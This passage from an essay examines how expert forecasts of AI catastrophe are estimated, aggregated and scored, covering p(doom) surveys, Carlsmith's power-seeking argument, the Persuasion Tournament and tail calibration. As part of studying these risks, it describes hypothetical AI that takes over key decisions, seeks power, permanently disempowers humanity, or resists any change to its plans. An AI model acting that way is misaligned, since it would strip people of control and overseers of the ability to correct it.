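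Karger and colleagues also dropped answers that implied a negative variance. This filter is more likely to exclude people who take rapid progress seriously and expect it to have large effects, but it affects only the analysis of why forecasts vary, not the headline medians. Before dropping any answers, the researchers contacted respondents whose answers looked inconsistent and let them revise. The researchers report that these revisions made little difference to the results.

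Together, these steps make the survey poor at detecting a minority that expects growth of 15 or 30 percent, though each step is reasonable for a group that mostly expects 1 to 7 percent. Plotting the individual raw answers would show such a minority much better than any of the fitted curves.

### Averaging a single probability

The same problem arises with p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 50 percent, the mean is 5.9 percent and the median is 1 percent.

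Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 50 percent means odds of 1, and 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. The method multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the *n*th root for *n* experts, and converts the result back into a probability:

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

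For the ten experts, *o* = (1/99)<sup>0.9</sup> = 0.016, which gives a probability of 1.6 percent. The table shows how the three summaries change with different answers.

| Answers from ten experts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1%, one says 50% | 5.9% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Nine say 1%, one says 99% | 10.8% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Nine say 0.1%, one says 50% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
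| Six say 1%, four say 50% | 20.6% | 1% | 6.0% |

The mean hardly changes when nine experts lower their estimate tenfold, because the tenth expert's estimate accounts for most of it. The median stays at 1 percent even when four of the ten experts give catastrophe a 50 percent chance. The geometric mean of odds depends on every expert's estimate, but a single answer of 0 percent would make it zero, or undefined if another expert answered 100 percent.

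*Aggregating forecasts*, a forum discussion, describes a test in which a version of this method had a better Brier score than both the mean and the median. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This version also raises the odds to a power, to push the combined forecast further from 50 percent. That makes sense when each expert has different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. The best power in that test was somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921.

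For the ten experts, one at 50 percent and nine at 1 percent, the lower value reduces the combined probability from 1.6 to 0.8 percent. The higher one reduces it to about 1 in 11 million, which is far lower than their estimates justify. A correction fitted to questions with known answers can't be assumed to work on a question where the experts may share the same ignorance.

### The AI Impacts survey

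Experts do give answers as far apart as 1 and 50 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10 percent.

The newest large survey on the question comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented,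 because those companies now publish less at these venues.

The survey asked how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. When AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2 percent. Of the respondents, 51 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

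Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, as 1, 10 and 25 percent, with answers as high as 100. The mean is above the median because the most worried quarter of respondents accounts for between half and 85 percent of it. If everyone in the lower three quarters had answered at the top of their quarter's range, the highest quarter would still need to average about 37 percent to bring the overall mean to 18.2. If they had all answered at the bottom, it would need to average about 62 percent.

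The median has a different weakness. Because people prefer round numbers, a few changed answers can move it a long way. It rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but only 51 percent of the answers in the combined 2024 data were 10 percent or higher. If about 15 of the 1,489 respondents had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have dropped below 10 percent, perhaps back to 5. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Opinion may have shifted, but the doubling of the median makes the shift look much clearer than it is.

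The quartiles are more informative than the mean or the median, because a quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and another quarter answered 25 percent or more.

### Choosing a summary for its purpose

Someone who wants the most accurate single forecast should use the method that has done best on similar questions. Quantile averaging has a good record for next year's growth, but no method has a record for growth under AI decades from now. Claims that one method is more accurate for that question therefore depend on the assumption that experts are all estimating the same thing with some error. Asking the experts which regime they expect tests that assumption directly.

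The best way to show disagreement between experts is to plot their individual answers, for instance as one dot per expert. The next best is a linear pool, if the chart also shows what share of the pool's width comes from differences between experts. A band between median percentiles is unsuitable because it leaves out the disagreement.

Decision-makers need probabilities that add up to 100 percent. The economists' mean probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress do, but their medians add up to 98.3 percent. The linear pool also keeps each regime separate, which a forecast of 8.75 percent does not. A finance ministry can therefore estimate what a policy would achieve under ordinary growth and under explosive growth, then weight the two estimates by their probabilities.

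But giving every expert equal weight is also a choice. Suppose a safeguard is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 3 percent. If nine experts say 1 percent and one says 50, the mean is 5.9 percent, which is above the threshold, while the median and the geometric mean of odds are below it. The weighted mean stays above 3 percent unless the government gives the lone expert less than about 40 percent of the weight of each other expert. An official can defend or reject such a weight after asking the expert for her reasons, which is much harder to do with a median.

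## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated

Experts may mean different things by an AI catastrophe. When three experts each put its probability at 10 percent, one may mean that AI kills everyone, another that people permanently lose control of their future, and another that a tenth of humanity dies. An official who wants to know whether the probability is above 3 percent must therefore find out which outcome each expert is estimating.

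### Which event, and by when

Extinction means that no people are left, while "existential catastrophe" is a broader term. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction and futures in which people survive but can never regain control or rebuild a civilisation. Other forecasters define a catastrophe by its death toll. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, defined it as an event that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

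Machines could take permanent control without killing anyone, and a disaster could kill a billion people but leave the rest free to rebuild. Extinction is harder to cause, since even the worst pandemic might miss a remote island. Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* that forecasters may rate AI as the most likely cause of extinction because it could hunt down the survivors.

The tournament's median forecasts for AI show how much the event and the date matter:

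| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

A journalist could truthfully report the risk from AI by 2100 as either 0.38 percent or 12 percent, although the second figure is more than 30 times the first.

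If the risk per year, *m*, stays constant, the probability of a catastrophe within *T* years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-mT}$$

The lower limit of Hubinger's estimate is a 10 percent risk per decade, which would add up to about 54 percent by 2100 if the rate were constant. Under the same assumption, a total risk of 10 percent by 2100 would mean only about 1.4 percent in the next decade. The rate is unlikely to be constant, because the danger depends on how capable AI is. The superforecasters' medians imply a yearly risk about 30 times as high between 2030 and 2050 as before 2030.

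Writers often confuse the events and dates that estimates refer to. Ord's well-known estimate of one in six, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points, is for an existential catastrophe in the century up to 2120. Growiec and Prettner report it as the probability of extinction by 2100, and so does Alexander. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on extinction risk, includes a warning that its figures differ in definition, conditions and time horizon.

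### Splitting the risk into four steps

Many estimates divide the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Growiec and Prettner use four:

- *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that transformative AI arrives by a chosen date. They mean AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that, if such AI arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
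- *p*<sub>3</sub> is the probability that, if AI takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*<sub>4</sub> is the probability that an AI with good goals at the start cannot correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

AI could take over without being hostile if companies hand over decisions one by one to keep up with competitors that already use AI managers and work faster and more cheaply. The last step covers slower failures. For example, an AI might cause pollution whose dangers nobody knew about when it took over, and then resist any change to its plans.

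The probability of a takeover is *p*<sub>1</sub> times *p*<sub>2</sub>. A takeover can then lead to catastrophe by two routes, bad goals from the start or good goals that later go wrong, and the formula adds these up inside the brackets:

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[\,p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\,\right]$$

With the values 0.5, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02, the chance of a takeover is 15 percent. The term in brackets is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7 percent, and multiplying the two gives a total risk of about 1 percent. The same steps give the probabilities of three better futures. The table shows all four outcomes for three sets of invented inputs.

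| *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, *p*<sub>3</sub>, *p*<sub>4</sub> | No transformative AI | Transformative AI, people in control | AI in control, people thrive | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.05, 0.02 | 50% | 35% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 29% | 11% |
| 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 5% | 10% | 30% | 56% |

Growiec and Prettner expect ordinary growth in the first column, faster growth in the second and explosive growth only in the third. They argue that slow human decisions would hold the economy back as long as people stayed in charge. If they are right, explosive growth and catastrophe both depend on a takeover, so a forecaster who raises the chance of one should usually raise the chance of the other. But their argument assumes that people in charge would make the daily decisions, which is contestable because people could set an economy's goals and leave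 those decisions to machines.

Similar values of p(doom) can also go with very different chances that people thrive under AI control. If all four inputs are 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 19 percent and the chance of thriving is 6 percent. If the inputs are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent and the chance of thriving is 65 percent.

Both sets come from a table in which Growiec and Prettner chose inputs that reproduce the published p(doom) of well-known people, so the table isn't evidence that those p(doom) figures are right. They know of no expert who has estimated these four steps.

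### Carlsmith's estimate and its reviewers

However, experts have estimated the steps of a similar argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), first made public in April 2021, divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Carlsmith asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. Superforecasters from the company Good Judgment later did the same, and Carlsmith published the comparison in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table also includes two of the earlier reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

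| Step, given all the earlier ones | Original report | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build highly capable AI that plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
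| Some systems seek power and cause at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product (arithmetic) | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree about the first four steps taken together. His numbers imply a 14 percent chance that power-seeking AI causes a trillion dollars of damage, and theirs imply about 10 percent. But his cumulative probability is ten times theirs after the fifth step and about 25 times theirs after the sixth. The sixth step isn't really a forecast because, as Carlsmith points out, whether permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe is largely a question of ethics.

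Kokotajlo and Thorstad agree almost exactly on when dangerous AI will be possible, but the overall probabilities of catastrophe they get by multiplying their estimates for each step differ by a factor of about two million. Most of the gap comes from two steps: Kokotajlo's probability that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI is 750 times Thorstad's, and his probability that AI takes power from humanity is 190 times Thorstad's. Evidence that AI is improving faster than expected would do little to narrow the gap, since they already nearly agree on timing.

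The 12 early reviewers gave overall estimates from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent, with a median of about 3 percent. These estimates were not meant to be very precise. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form the reviewers filled in, asked only for "a loose sense" of how they regarded each claim.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Modest changes to the probabilities he multiplied could produce an increase that large. Raising each of the first five by about 15 percent of its value, for example from 40 to 46 percent, would have doubled the product.

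### What multiplication can get wrong

Forecasters have to estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. People find this hard, and ignoring the earlier steps usually makes the product too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has an 80 percent chance of happening if control is hard and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 percent. But the steps tend to happen together, so the correct answer is the average of 0.8<sup>6</sup>, which is 26 percent, and 0.2<sup>6</sup>, which is almost zero. That average is 13 percent, more than eight times the first estimate.

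Multiplying many steps can also make the final estimate too low, because caution at each step compounds. A person who is nearly sure of a step may write 90 percent instead of 99, because 99 sounds arrogant. Six steps at 99 percent multiply to 94 percent, but six at 90 percent multiply to only 53. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo raised it in his review, and his overall estimate of 65 percent is well above the 44 percent that his steps imply. The superforecasters' direct estimate was five times the product of their step estimates, though some of that difference may arise because multiplying the medians of a group's answers doesn't give the median of the group's products.

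Nate Soares, who gave the highest estimate among the reviewers, objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival took six steps with an 80 percent chance each, its probability would be 26 percent and the probability of catastrophe would be 74 percent. A writer can therefore make either outcome look unlikely by dividing it into steps and multiplying their probabilities.

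The direct estimates aren't necessarily better. Someone with a vivid story in mind can overestimate the probability of the whole as easily as she can underestimate the probabilities of its parts. The experiments with almanac questions described earlier found that breaking up the questions didn't improve accuracy. When the two estimates differ, the forecaster should review the steps to find which ones she doesn't believe.

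A chain of steps also misses every catastrophe that happens another way. Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say the total risk is higher than their estimate. Carlsmith, as quoted in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his six steps. Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, raised his own estimate from 30 percent to between 35 and 40 percent to cover every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the report therefore treats the product of the steps' probabilities as a lower bound. Omissions matter most for low estimates. A separate 1 percent risk from misuse would double the 1 percent case in the formula's table but hardly change the 56 percent case.

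Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, worries about the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. When the probability of each step is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, a few combinations of high values can dominate the average. Bates prefers a method that gives those combinations less weight, and estimates the probability of catastrophe at 1.6 percent.

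*Dissolving AI Risk* is right that most combinations may give a low risk, but the relevant probability for a single event is the ordinary mean. If a surgeon thinks an operation is equally likely to carry a 0.1 percent risk or a 20 percent risk, her patient faces a risk of about 10 percent. The geometric mean, 1.4 percent, would understate that risk. In the essay's forum discussion, Bates accepted that there is also a reasonable argument for using the ordinary mean.

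### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people who disagree about such risks would agree more after arguing at length. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting exercise in which participants answered 59 questions about long-run risks. They made their first forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. Later the organisers brought the two types together. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the task.

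The institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert's was 3 percent. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' ranged from nearly zero to 1 percent.

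*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is generally.

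The result is weaker evidence about the power of argument than it may appear, because several participants said afterwards that they had argued very little. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting his own reasoning by the time it came. Another thought written comments were the wrong format for such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

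The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Experts from outside that movement might have given lower estimates.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together a concerned group and a sceptical group to find out what would change their minds. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. The sceptics would learn more from seeing AI seek power in harmful ways, or from the development of lethal technologies. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term effects on the economy, so growth figures for the next few years may settle the dispute among economists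 but not the one about catastrophe.

The groups disagreed less about risks over longer periods. Some sceptics seem to consider a catastrophe possible but expect it much later. A forecast that stops in 2100 understates how much they agree with the other group.

More recent estimates haven't closed the gap. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with about 3 percentage points from AI. These forecasters have a reason to answer too low, because they can't lose points for underestimating the chance of extinction if it happens. The AI researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a median of 10 percent, but for an event that included a permanent loss of human power.

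### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the organisers asked people from the same sample for odds instead of percentages. They first showed respondents ten known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk.

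| Median answer | As a percentage | As odds | Change (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

People who think extinction is "very unlikely" apparently choose a number that looks very low in the format they are given. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, they may choose 1 or 2 percent. When the odds of dying from lightning are given for comparison, they choose one in many millions. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that such questions have no natural limits on a guess. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that the country isn't a microstate and can't have more people than the world, but no similar common knowledge rules out an extinction risk of one in a thousand or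 one in a billion.

The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, or even to what people believe. It also changed the form of the answer and the examples at the same time. A follow-up could show the same rare events to people who answer in percentages, and more familiar events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, to people who answer in odds.

The tournament didn't test the odds format on its experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already thought about their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their answers by a factor of several hundred. Low answers are the most at risk, because someone who says 1 percent may mean "almost certainly not".

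### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They don't object to the forecasts as research. But they argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download. A probability can be part of that justification only if the forecaster can explain how they arrived at it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the possible explanations and reject each.

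A forecaster could estimate the probability by counting similar cases from the past, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of cases a reference class. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

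A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers know how often small asteroids hit the Earth and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Scientists have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

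Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe ultimately rest on judgement, which forecasters can sometimes support with a good track record. But predicting elections well doesn't show skill at predicting extinction. A track record on ordinary questions also gives little evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, because such events rarely happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among those concerned about AI safety, stating a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause.

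They conclude that governments should choose policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would increase the danger.

The argument about reference classes is strong for extinction but weaker for the early steps toward it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they approve of forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Forecasters can test their skill at predicting when AI will master some kind of work, and a trillion dollars of damage would be easy to observe. But Carlsmith and the superforecasters roughly agree on those steps. They mainly disagree about whether a serious failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and the lack of similar cases is the biggest problem for that question.

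Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because training in forecasting has improved predictions more than subject knowledge has in other fields. That preference now has less support, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the tournament's 38 resolved questions.

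One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and policies should also make sense if the risk is high. This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that a policy must do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, because the rule excludes any safeguard whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many people would accept that principle about liberty, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts.

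Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities for unique events can be useful, even for policy. She worked for Metaculus when she wrote it and co-wrote the tournament paper, so she has a stake in the question. According to a summary of the paper, she thinks that probabilities let people check who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they work well alongside scenarios. The first point holds for AI progress but not for extinction, because nobody would be alive to check the predictions.

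Numbers make disagreement easier to find. If Carlsmith and Thorstad had both written that catastrophe was "unlikely", readers wouldn't have known that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 200,000, or which steps caused the difference. Labels can also obscure how high an estimate is. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

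A decision may not require a precise estimate. If a safeguard is worth its cost at any risk above 0.1 percent, the median estimates of both tournament groups justify it. If the threshold is 1 percent, only the AI experts' median does. Growiec and Prettner find that even a small risk warrants large spending on safety, which implies a low threshold.

Another reader of the essay argued that AI risk has no baseline that excludes safety work, a problem better forecasting wouldn't solve. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI developers already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 3 percent has therefore assumed some amount of safety work, usually without saying how much. To judge a new safeguard, an official needs the probability of catastrophe with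 and without it, and she can't work out the difference from a single p(doom).

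## Why calibration can hardly be checked in the extreme tail

In the Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. If these were forecasts of daily rain in a desert, three to five months of records would usually show which was better. No such record exists for extinction, and every substitute has weaknesses.

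### Checking forecasts of events that recur

Checking the calibration of rain forecasts means comparing the stated probabilities with how often it rained. For a quantity such as economic growth, it means recording the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on.

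A calibrated forecast can still be useless, like that of the forecaster who said "50 percent" every morning. Statisticians therefore also use scoring rules, which give each forecast a penalty that depends on what happened. Three common ones are

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2$$

$$\text{Logarithmic} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

$$\text{Interval} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which the outcome misses the range})$$

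In the Brier score, *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0. The range from *l* to *u* is a central interval that should miss the outcome with probability *α*.

All three are proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*, her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* equals *p*.

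A proper score can favour the wrong forecaster for a long time. The forecaster in the worked example gave explosive growth a 14 percent chance and published an 80 percent range of 0.7 to 13.3 percent. Someone who ignores the explosive regime would publish 0.6 to 4.4 percent. In a year with 2.5 percent growth, the interval scores (lower is better) are 12.6 for the wide range and 3.8 for the narrow one. In a year with 15 percent growth, they are 29.6 and 109.8. As long as growth stays ordinary, the person who ignores the explosive regime scores better every year, whether or not she is right to ignore it.

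### Telling 0.38 percent from 3 percent

Suppose two forecasters give the tournament's two medians for the same event. The table shows their penalties after one trial.

| Penalty (arithmetic) | Says 0.38% | Says 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, if the event doesn't happen | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| Logarithmic, if it doesn't happen | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Brier, if it happens | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Logarithmic, if it happens | 5.6 | 3.5 |

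If nothing happens, both forecasters score almost perfectly. The forecaster with the lower estimate gave this result a probability of 99.62 percent and the other gave it 97 percent, so the odds shift toward the lower estimate by a factor of 0.9962 / 0.97, or 1.027. An observer who thought both estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 50.7 percent chance.

Repeated trials add up. If the true probability is *p* and the rival's estimate is *q*, each trial adds on average

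$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of *p*. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3. If 3 percent is right, this takes about 83 independent trials. If 0.38 percent is right, it takes about 160. Even then, luck can mislead. With a true probability of 3 percent, there is an 8 percent chance that 83 trials produce no event at all, and the evidence would then favour the wrong forecaster by 9 to 1.

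In the desert, each day is roughly a new trial, but the extinction forecasts have only one trial, which lasts until 2100. Dividing it into years doesn't help, because each year of survival shifts the odds only slightly, and by 2100 the shifts multiply to the same 1.027.

Larger disagreements are only somewhat easier to settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 22-person adversarial collaboration, described earlier, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. If the century ended without such a catastrophe, the odds that the sceptics had the better forecast would rise by a factor of only 1.25.

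The Brier score is also no longer proper for forecasts of extinction, meaning that it doesn't reward honest reports, because nobody would be left to calculate a score or pay a prize. A forecaster who believes extinction has probability *p* and reports *r* gets a score of *r*² if humanity survives and no score if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is therefore (1 − *p*)*r*². For any *p* below 1, this is lowest at *r* = 0, so her best strategy is to report that extinction is impossible.

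### Judging forecasters only after disasters

The opposite bias appears when people judge forecasts only after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. They later won their appeal. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use both cases to introduce a statistical problem, which is that always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy if forecasters are judged only when a catastrophe occurs.

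The demonstration used 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome combined a part that a skilled forecaster could see in advance with a larger part that nobody could. An uninformed forecaster always gave the long-run average. An "extremist" knew as much as the skilled forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast, a huge exaggeration given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
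|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Those outcomes were extreme largely because the unpredictable part happened to be high, which an honest forecaster couldn't have known in advance. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that if a shop reviews its sales forecasts only on days when the strawberries sell out, the forecasts will look too low even if they are calibrated.

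A reviewer can avoid the trap by sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Someone who wants to judge a prophet of financial crises should look at every year in which he predicted one, including the quiet years. Lerch and colleagues also recommend scores that cover all outcomes but give extra weight to a chosen region:

$$\int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no higher than *z*, and **1** is 1 if the actual outcome *y* was no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold *z*, each weighted by *w*(*z*). If all the weights are 1, the result is the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure of accuracy for full distributions.

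With all the weight on the top 5 percent, the penalties in the simulation were 0.018 for the skilled forecaster, 0.019 for the uninformed one and 0.575 for the extremist. This score penalizes the extremist's exaggeration heavily, but it barely distinguishes the skilled forecaster from the uninformed one.

### Why average scores say little about the tail

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proved that for every proper score and almost any true distribution, there is a forecast with a much fatter tail than the true distribution and an expected score almost as good.

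Mixing a small share of a more extreme distribution into the true one produces such a forecast. Suppose growth always follows the ordinary bell curve of the worked example, and one forecaster predicts exactly that. A rival gives this curve a weight of 99 percent and the explosive curve 1 percent. The rival's expected logarithmic score is worse by only 0.01 a year, so it would take about 300 years to collect evidence of 20 to 1 against the explosive regime. With a weight of 0.1 percent, it would take about 3,000 years. Lowering the weight brings the scores closer together, but the far end of the rival's tail always has the shape of the explosive curve.

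Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, showed that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

Brehmer and Strokorb's result concerns the ultimate shape of a tail. They note that most users need something less extreme, such as a high percentile, which a suitable score can assess. However, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper, notes that forecasts with nearly equal scores may have different tails, and that testing forecasts of rare events can take large samples even with the right score.

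### Calibrated overall, wrong at the extremes

Allen and colleagues proposed checking the tail separately. The check starts from a high threshold *t*, such as 15 millimetres of rain in a day, and has two parts. The number of outcomes above the threshold should match the number that the forecasts implied:

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\text{sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding } t} \approx 1$$

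The outcomes above the threshold should also be as severe as the forecasts implied. For each of them, the statistician calculates

$$z = \frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

which is the percentile of the outcome *y* within the part of the forecast above *t*. These values should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. A forecast is tail calibrated if both parts hold ever more closely as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome.

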